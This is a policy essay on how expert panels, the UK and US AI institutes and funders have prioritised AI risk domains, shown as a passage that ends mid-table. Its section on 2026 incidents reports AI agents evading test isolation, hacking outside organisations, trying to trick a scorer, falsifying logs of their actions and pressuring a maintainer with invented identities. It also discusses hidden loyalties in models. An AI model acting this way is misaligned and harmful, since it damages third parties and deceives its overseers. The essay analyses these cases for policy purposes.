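Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. Virologists, for example, overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. They found that their results broadly agreed with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. That is a loose check, because a 10% risk would justify very different spending from a 1% risk.

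Repeated rounds can correct misunderstandings about a question but can't supply missing evidence. The experts may also influence one another. In later rounds, the Delphi survey pre-filled the form with each expert's earlier answers, so someone without a strong view could leave them unchanged.

### Comparing the two rankings

Both panels agree that weapons, hacking and deceptive AI deserve attention, but their agreement is weaker evidence because both drew heavily on people who already work on AI risk. The panels also answered different questions. A risk can be very severe without any promising technical research to fund, as may be true of power centralization, and O'Brien's team deliberately excluded governance research from its list.

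Neither survey measures how fast AI capabilities are growing. Experts in the Delphi study may have allowed for rising capability when looking five years ahead, but they weren't asked how fast they expected it to rise. Both panels also answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their answers don't reflect the clearest sign yet of growing autonomy and hacking skill.

Neglectedness is missing too. O'Brien and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as underfunded. Their evidence includes written comments, from five of the 31 people who favoured such work, that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. The study didn't compare spending across research areas, so a funder would still have to find out what others already spend.

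The experts differed most from several institutions on misinformation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion about five months before the Delphi survey began, yet the experts ranked false information in the top five for severity and disinformation third among their concerns. In this study, false information means unintended errors, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice, so its high score is weak evidence of concern about election propaganda. The ranking of disinformation campaigns, a separate entry, is better evidence that experts still worried about deliberate influence.

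Part of the disagreement comes from which harms each side counts. OpenAI's threshold covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, while the Delphi scale also covers harm to democracy. The experts' severity score gives weight to moderate harms that are very likely, whereas OpenAI's list is for extreme ones. Someone could accept the experts' ratings and still leave false information off a short list of potential catastrophes. They would then need another list for less extreme, much more common harms.

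## How government institutes and funders changed their priorities

Governments, unlike expert panels, decide which risks get public money and staff. In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes and put more emphasis on security. Names are easy to change, so the institutes' publications since then and government spending are better evidence of their priorities.

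### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary at the time, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on AI's role in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The announcement also ruled out any focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

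Kyle (2025) explained his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute. He gave no figures for either claim. He also warned that AI models themselves could become a source of danger, so "security" didn't refer only to human attackers.

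In Munich, Kyle said the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's publications mostly support both claims. It lists about 25 blog posts from the year before the renaming, and none has bias or free speech in its title. In May 2024 it was already testing models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. The institute may have worked on bias without publishing anything, but the government seems to have dropped a commitment more than an active programme.

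The AI Security Institute kept persuasion among its priorities. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence, which covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people. The institute chose domains where the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, where advanced AI particularly increases the risk, and where a government research body is well placed to help.

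In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a shorter list in answer to a question in the House of Lords. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), mentions cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but not persuasion. The omission doesn't mean that the government had dropped persuasion, since the research agenda has almost the same sentence and lists human influence a few paragraphs later. *Science* also published the institute's large persuasion study less than six weeks after Lloyd's answer.

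The institute has labelled four blog posts "Human Influence" since the renaming, compared with one before it. The four posts cover voters' use of chatbots, the persuasion study, how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The institute has published about 70 posts since the renaming, so the share on human influence rose only slightly, from 4% to about 6%.

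Judging by their titles and summaries, at least 14 of the later posts are mainly about loss of control, at least eight about hacking, three about crime and two about biology. These counts are a poor guide to the effort behind each domain, because a post about a study of tens of thousands of people counts the same as one about a small software tool. The institute also withholds some of its most sensitive work, and its agenda gives no details of its research on dual-use science, so biology probably gets far more attention than two posts suggest.

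The institute's grants favour loss of control more clearly. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for "systemic" safety, under a scheme that had opened before the renaming. It then launched a £5 million fund for work on problems such as misuse and the failure of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and its partners, more than five times the size of that fund, and had chosen its first 60 projects.

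### The objections in Britain

Critics mainly objected to what the government had left out. One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the new scope explicitly excluded bias. He accepted that national security was an essential duty, but argued that the government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The government had previously promised that the institute would address a wider range of harms. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact also objected to the change.

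After the UK AI Safety Institute announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that using advanced AI in defence creates security risks of its own, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. On this view, an institute that works closely with the military might pay too little attention to the dangers of military AI.

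Kyle answered the first objection for the government in his letter by saying that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and through work on AI assurance, which checks whether systems are safe and responsible to use. This is a reasonable division of labour, since a specialist in pathogens has no special skill at finding discrimination in hiring software. But it works only if the other programmes last. In July 2026 the government split up Kyle's former department, and its *Machinery of Government changes* doesn't mention who will take over the work on bias.

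The same reorganisation separated the institute from the government's work on disinformation. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while powers over online safety, misinformation and disinformation went to the expanded culture and media department. The institute's researchers can still study how a chatbot persuades people, but officials who want to act on the findings through social media companies now work in a different department.

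### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave much more political reasons than Kyle had. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

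CAISI would be industry's main contact in the federal government and would assess "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with rival countries' AI, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and resist foreign regulations it considered unnecessary. The statement mentions malign influence only in connection with adversaries' AI, so it is unclear whether CAISI's remit would cover an American chatbot that manipulated American voters.

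Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the government had shifted its priorities from long-term risk reduction and developer accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

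CAISI's testing supports MacKenzie's view. The original institute had already set up a taskforce on national security testing with defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make CAISI permanent by law, thinks the original institute and CAISI had "many of the same functions" (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). CAISI's autumn 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek fits the new interest in foreign models.

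The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would raise this to $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

CAISI has also had trouble using its expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Some of its findings still became public in July, when the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

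Transformer, which is funded mainly by the AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, estimates CAISI's 2026 resources at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and, according to the Mint opinion article *AI oversight*, an annual budget of about £66 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Private reports to developers wouldn't appear in those lists, but the gap is consistent with the difference in resources.

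### The consortium and the international network

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium, founded in 2023, had brought together more than 280 outside organisations to help NIST develop ways to measure AI. NIST says the renamed consortium will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI.

Two of the consortium's six task groups show why its new name is a poor guide to its work. One is a chemical and biological security group that existed before the renaming and that NIST is restarting. Another has both "bias" and misinformation in its description, although the administration that announced it had dropped "safety" from the institute's name. This group aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Its concern is chatbots giving analysts false answers, so its budget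 isn't spending on election disinformation.

In December 2025 the international network of institutes replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. Australia still calls its body the AI Safety Institute, and the British institute signed an agreement with it in May 2026.

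The network had already been doing technical testing, so in this case the new name describes the work more accurately than the old one did. A joint exercise in July 2025 covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. At a meeting in Seoul a year later, members worked on best practice for evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

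### Where Britain's new money goes

In October 2026 the British government announced over £415 million of new spending on AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK. The table sorts the main items by risk domain and adds two from elsewhere in the Budget.

| Item | New money | Risk domain |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biology |
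| National Cyber Shield and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £130 million | Cyber offence |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Several |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents | £40 million | Loss of control |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Jobs and living standards |

None of the main items is for disinformation, persuasion or emotional dependence, though some of the institute's £120 million may go to its human influence team. The institute's expansion depends on how many years the money covers. If the government spread it over three years, it would add £40 million a year to a budget of about £66 million, an increase of roughly 60%.

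Adding up spending by domain is difficult because budget lines rarely match risk domains. £65 million of the biosecurity money is for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures, which would also help against natural outbreaks. The cyber defences will also help against attackers who don't use AI. Counting all of this as spending on AI risk would make both domains look less neglected than they are.

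Whether biology or cyber received more new money also depends on whether the announcements overlap. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. If that total includes the £130 million in the table, biology received slightly more than cyber. If it is separate, cyber received £284 million, far more than biology.

Companies' contributions shift resources towards biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is twice the £100 million of public money for the laboratory. But credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can't use them to pay scientists or buy equipment, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value.

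These government figures leave out philanthropic grants, developers' own safety research, and what hospitals, banks and social media companies spend on protection. They also cover only new money, so a domain that receives none in a given year may not be neglected if it already has a large budget.

Even so, a small grant could increase funding for work on human influence by a much larger proportion than funding for biosecurity. If the British institute's human influence team receives 5% of the institute's annual budget, a guess based loosely on the team's share of blog posts, it gets about £3.3 million a year. Another £1 million would increase that by 30%, but would add only 0.6% to the new biosecurity money. Human influence therefore looks relatively neglected, though neglect alone doesn't justify a grant.

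### Why priorities changed

Governments may have changed their priorities because of evidence about capabilities, because of politics, or because they wanted to give security institutes the work they do best.

The evidence supported more work on autonomy and hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that success rates in its tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the October 2026 spending to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The British government had probably planned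 most of the package before the shutdowns, but the earlier incidents could have influenced it.

The British institute also had an incident, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026 the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). The incident is a strong reason to fund work on controlling agents, and also a warning that more testing of dangerous capabilities can create risks unless the tests are secure.

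Evidence about capabilities can't explain the whole pattern. The institute's large persuasion study wasn't published when Kyle announced the renaming; it came out as a preprint five months later, in July 2025. But it had been public for about 15 months by the 2026 Budget, which still had no separate item for persuasion. Ministers may reasonably have given more weight to the lack of measurable effects on elections than to opinion changes in experiments. That would be a judgment about harm, however, and Kyle's argument was about rising capabilities.

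Politics explains more of the American change. Lutnick complained about censorship, cited no new test results and left the budget flat. The later removal of CAISI's head and the ban on publishing had no obvious connection to which capabilities were advancing fastest. Britain had the same government before and after the renaming, so a change of party can't be the cause. Kyle made his announcement less than four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, which is consistent with a wish to stay close to Washington, but he didn't give that as a reason in the announcement or in his letter. The government did present the change as part of its plan for economic growth, and announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day.

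The division of expertise better explains what the British institute chose to study. The institute can work with intelligence and defence specialists on classified threats, which a university or charity usually can't. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. Online disinformation depends more on social media companies and media regulation, so it makes sense for the culture and media department to handle it.

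If that explanation is right, other public bodies should have the money and authority to deal with the harms that security institutes leave out. Britain has partly done this for jobs by funding the AI Economics Institute. It has also given the culture department powers over disinformation, but the main AI measures in the Budget include no dedicated item for the department. Until the department also has researchers who can measure harm from AI persuasion, most of the government's expertise on the subject will probably remain in an institute whose main job is security.

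## Whether the shift of attention went too far

Critics of the shift think developers and governments now put too much weight on hacking, weapons and runaway agents, and too little on harms that are slower or harder to test for. The best evidence against this view is that in 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into real computer systems without permission.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had meant the agents in its hacking test to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got around those controls, left one another messages and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were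 among those 198. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The most common aim in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They falsified some records of their own actions, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's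 scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover how far the intrusion went or how well the company's safeguards worked. Most of what the public knows about the damage therefore comes from the companies involved.

Other incidents came to light over the following months, many of them collected in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026):

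- In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its hacking skill.
- In May and June, agents made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government archive, though the evaluation group Transluce couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI.
- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website for Australian health statistics but reached no personal information, according to the Australian government.
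- On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests.
- In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.
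- During the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware, and it was hard to stop even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.
- In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, and Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack one of them.
- The same month, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*.
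- In October, agents in an outside company's alignment test probed a research group's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.
- In November, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's agent had left its test environment and taken customer data, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

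### Severe harm or poor containment?

None of these incidents is known to have come close to causing severe harm, even by the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Mills cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, most of them not known to have hurt anyone. That number includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is a poor measure of how often agents go wrong in normal use. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000 runs.

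Many critics blame the companies' security. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their break-ins to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told to hack a fictional target and hacked a real one instead. That is good evidence of hacking skill and careless testing, but weak evidence that the models were inclined to break rules.

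The Hugging Face case is different because the agents worked around restrictions, and some carried on after writing that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. Better isolation might have stopped them, but it wouldn't have changed their tendency to do this. The incident therefore justifies more work on loss of control as well as on the security of test environments.

A run of incidents without severe harm is also less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected. Suppose none of them suffered severe harm, and each case had the same independent chance $p$ of causing it. A run of 100 harmless cases would still happen 5% of the time if

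$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx 0.03$$

So the record is compatible with a chance of up to about 3% per case, which would be intolerable if such cases became common. The cases weren't really independent or alike, and more capable agents could do more damage. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, accepts that the incidents caused no significant damage, but argues that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It has ranked this risk first since 2016, so the incidents strengthened a view it already held.

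The clearest evidence of harm in cyber offence comes from human attackers. In July 2026 a programmer published ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents carry out security tests largely on their own. Criminals and spies were using it within weeks. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China had used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. A person still steered the agents at key points. According to Help Net Security, Google's researchers consider the use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. Because these attacks had real targets and hostile intent, they are a better reason to pay attention to hacking than an accident in a test is.

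### Harms that build up slowly

Worry about sudden harms can draw attention away from slow ones, even when the worry is well founded. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

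Invented numbers show why an analyst could miss this. Suppose lesser harms remove 5% of a society's resilience each year, so that about 60% is left after ten years. If the chance of a shock larger than size $x$ is proportional to $1/x^2$, the yearly chance of collapse has risen by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.95^{10}}\right)^{2} \approx 2.8$$

An analyst who counted only the direct damage from each lesser harm would miss this increase and probably blame the collapse entirely on the final shock. However, nobody has measured resilience in this way, and AI could also strengthen resilience by helping engineers repair software or correcting people's false beliefs.

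*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without an attack or an escape. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need weakens as AI takes over more of these roles. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Competition makes this hard to stop, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Companies can then use their economic power to gain political influence and weaken the rules that protect people's remaining role. Each AI system could do what its owner wanted throughout, so testing models individually might not reveal a problem.

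This scenario could meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", since Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent. It would have much more trouble meeting the requirement that a harm be measurable.

It is also far from certain. Some governments that depend on oil revenue neglect their citizens, which supports the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people even when the state needs less of their work. People could also use AI to understand what was happening and organise against it.

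Defenders of the shift can reply that other regulators already deal with social harms. This is partly true of chatbot harms, which consumer-protection authorities and state governments have taken up. The reply is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because a labour ministry, a competition authority and an election regulator would each see part of the problem, but none would be responsible for how the parts combine.

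Still, a security institute that tests models before release isn't well placed to fill that gap. Useful evidence would include the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and the number of official decisions that no person reviews. Kulveit and colleagues call for better measurement of human influence, and a national statistics office could do much of this without taking specialists away from work on hacking or biology.

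### Does attention follow what is easy to measure?

Another criticism is that evaluators have confused the risks they can test with the risks that matter. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, divides evaluation into three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. Their review of existing evaluations found that most were at the first level and very few at the other two.

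This criticism is partly right, because OpenAI deliberately tracks only risks it can measure or expects to be able to measure. Measurable risks also have an advantage in public debate, because a minister can cite a doubling time to justify spending on cyber defence, while nobody can calculate one for loss of trust.

But ease of measurement doesn't explain the whole pattern. Researchers had measured persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people, and persuasion still lost attention. Biology kept its funding even though laboratory results were much less alarming than results from written tests. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test for, yet OpenAI had no release test for it in April 2025. Much of the recent concern about agents came from unplanned incidents rather than rising benchmark scores. The criticism is strongest for effects on whole societies, which have neither a standard test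 nor an agreed unit of measurement.

The usual defence of the shift is that vague risks give evaluators nothing to test. If a government told a developer to test for "erosion of trust", the two could argue indefinitely about which result should stop a release. The developer could also pass by choosing an easy test. This justifies keeping vague risks out of release rules, but it is a poor reason to withhold funding from research that would make them less vague. Autonomy, for example, also had no common unit until METR introduced the time horizon in 2025.

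### Concentration of power

A small group could use AI to gain control over a country, or a few companies could gain lasting control over an economy. The Delphi panel put this risk, which it called power centralization, among the five most likely to be catastrophic even with mitigation. But it isn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories, one of the four risks the EU code always requires developers to assess, or a named domain in the British institute's research agenda.

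*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make the political version of this risk worse. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace many of them. The essay describes three dangers: leaders could deploy AI openly loyal to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into a widely used model, or a small group could have sole access to a decisive capability.

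The panel's scale may also understate how bad the outcome could be. Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, in the same top category as more than a million deaths. They acknowledge that its severity might be closer to that of more than 100 million deaths. But some panel members may have been thinking of a $100 billion economic loss when they gave power centralization a high chance of catastrophe, so we can't tell from the survey how likely they considered a lasting dictatorship.

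Parts of this risk are specific enough to test. An evaluator could check whether a model refuses to help plan an illegal seizure of power, and whether it still refuses when the request appears to come from its developer or a head of government. Auditors could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether another team finds it. Failing to find one in a real model would be weak evidence that there isn't one, because a well-made hidden loyalty might appear only in rare situations.

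Conflicts of interest make such tests less likely. A government institute has little incentive to investigate how its own government could misuse AI, and a developer has little incentive to publish a test of whether its leaders could do so. Competition authorities and courts provide some protection, but a group attempting a coup would try to take control of them. Independent evaluators with access to the models would be better placed to run these tests.

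Reducing the concentration of power also conflicts directly with safeguards against hacking. When OpenAI limits a model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group, it keeps them from criminals but gives that group a capability few others have. Opening access to everyone would reduce that advantage but would also help attackers. A better compromise is to give access to many independent defenders and have outsiders check who receives it. Adding power concentration to the list of risks could therefore change how developers design safeguards for hacking, as well as how much they spend on each domain.

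### The cost of dividing attention

Work on slow harms takes effort away from preventing a sudden catastrophe, which matters if one is near. Suppose a team can spend the next three years on either a fast risk or a slow one. The fast risk has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of those years, and the team's work would remove a tenth of that chance, or about 0.9 percentage points in total. The slow risk has a 20% chance of becoming irreversible over 15 years, and the team's work would also remove a tenth of that chance, or 2 points.

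If work on the slow risk would be just as useful three years from now, the team should deal with the fast one first, because it loses nothing by waiting. But if the delay halves what the work can achieve, the team loses 1 point, slightly more than it gains on the fast risk. A funder needs to know how quickly the opportunity to prevent a slow harm disappears, which a growth rate for AI capabilities doesn't measure.

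The trade-off is also smaller for people than for money, because economists and political scientists can study slow harms while drawing few specialists away from biology. The two sides compete mainly for money and political attention, which are easier to redirect.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts. People disagree about how soon agents could cause a catastrophe, whether societies would notice slow harms in time to reverse them, and whether other regulators will act. Evidence could narrow these disagreements. For example, critics of the shift would have to take loss of control more seriously if agents kept breaking out of well-isolated environments, and defenders would have to take gradual disempowerment more seriously if people's political influence fell steadily as AI took over their work.

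Evidence can't settle how to compare many small harms with a few vast ones. Consider a harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year and another that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who thinks that very large disasters are worse than their death tolls alone suggest could give each harm a weight of

$$W = p\,D^{a}$$

where $p$ is its probability, $D$ is the number of deaths and $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 1.2$, the rare disaster counts about four times as much as the certain deaths. With $a = 0.8$, it counts only a quarter as much. No test of an AI model can show which value of $a$ is right.

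Philosophers disagree about whether enough minor harms, such as headaches, can outweigh a death. If they can, bad advice to hundreds of millions of chatbot users might deserve as much attention as a rare attack; otherwise it might never do so, however many people received it. Views about future generations matter even more. A 0.01% chance of human extinction amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths if only the 8 billion people alive today count. If a trillion future people count as well, the expected loss is more than 100 million lives, enough to put extinction risk at the top of almost any ranking.

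These differences in values separate people who worry most about fraud, sycophancy and fake nude images from people who worry most about pandemics and takeovers. The differences are no reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment or a permanent dictatorship, because either would be a vast harm even if it arrived in small steps. Someone who gives priority to vast harms should rank them by how likely and preventable they are, regardless of how long they take.

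## Following the fastest trend or hedging against its reversal

Even people who agree on which harms matter most can disagree about how much to trust a growth trend. A funder who expects the trends of 2026 to continue will put nearly all new money into work on hacking and autonomous agents, while one with doubts will keep some for biology, persuasion and emotional dependence.

Following the trend means giving the next unit of effort, such as a million dollars or a year of a specialist's time, to the domain where capability will reach its danger threshold soonest at its current growth rate. Hedging means spreading the effort across domains so that it still does a reasonable amount of good if the trend does not continue.

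A follower also has to allow for how long safeguards take to build. Suppose hacking will reach its threshold in 12 months and its safeguard takes 6 months to build, while biology will reach its threshold in 24 months and its safeguard takes 36. Work on the hacking safeguard can wait six months, but the biology safeguard will be a year late even if work starts today. A careful follower would start with biology, if a late safeguard is still worth having.

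### Why short lead times favour following

When a danger arrives early, few people have had time to work on it, so extra work counts for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI comes within 20 years ($S$, for soon) with work for a world where it takes 20 to 70 years ($L$, for later):

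$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $v$ is the value of a little extra work, $p$ is the probability of that world, $n$ is how well today's work fits the problem, and $r$ is the total work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, the early world is less than a quarter as likely as the later one, but extra work on it is about three times as valuable.

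The result is fragile. The five estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the answer falls to about 0.5, which favours the later world. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work in future, and in that model work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He concluded that neither kind of work is more valuable than the other by several orders of magnitude, so both deserve attention.

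His argument also supports following the fastest trend less than it first appears to, because it favours dangers that might come early and that few people will have worked on. Hacking may come early, but it now attracts a great deal of money. A sudden jump in persuasiveness next year is unlikely, but it would be early and hardly anyone would be ready for it.

### Wrong trends and shared causes

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress before 2030 will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They don't say which is most likely. Hedging between domains helps when a different domain becomes the one that most needs effort. A general slowdown wouldn't be a reason to hedge, because if every doubling time became twice as long, every threshold would be twice as far away and their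 order would stay the same.

An agent that breaks out of its test environment is both a hacking problem and a control problem, so money spent on the faster-growing capability may partly protect against the other, which helps a funder who follows the fastest trend. But a funder who splits a budget equally between hacking and autonomous agents has barely hedged, because both depend heavily on programming skill and would probably slow down together. Persuasion or emotional dependence would be a better hedge, since a change in how developers train models for conversation can affect them without making a model better at programming.

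*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should hedge by giving priority to avoiding disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and to keeping its later options open.

### A model with two domains

In this invented example, a funder divides a budget between domain A, where capability is growing fastest, and domain B. The weights represent the benefit of effort in each domain.

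| | Probability | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 70% | 8 | 2 |
| Trend reverses | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 3.5 |

With linear returns, the last dollar spent in a domain does as much good as the first. A dollar spent in A therefore always does more good on average, so the whole budget should go to A, despite a 30% chance that this turns out badly.

With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending does equal good, a funder who gives a share $x$ to A should maximise

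$$V(x) = 6.5\,\ln x + 3.5\,\ln(1-x)$$

At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in both domains, so $6.5/x = 3.5/(1-x)$, which gives 65% for A and 35% for B. Someone certain that the trend will hold would use the weights 8 and 2 and choose 80–20. Diminishing returns alone put a fifth of the budget into B, and doubt about the trend adds another 15 percentage points.

If $q$ is the probability of reversal, the best share for A under logarithmic returns is $0.8 - 0.5q$.

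| Probability of reversal | Best split, linear returns (A–B) | Best split, logarithmic returns (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
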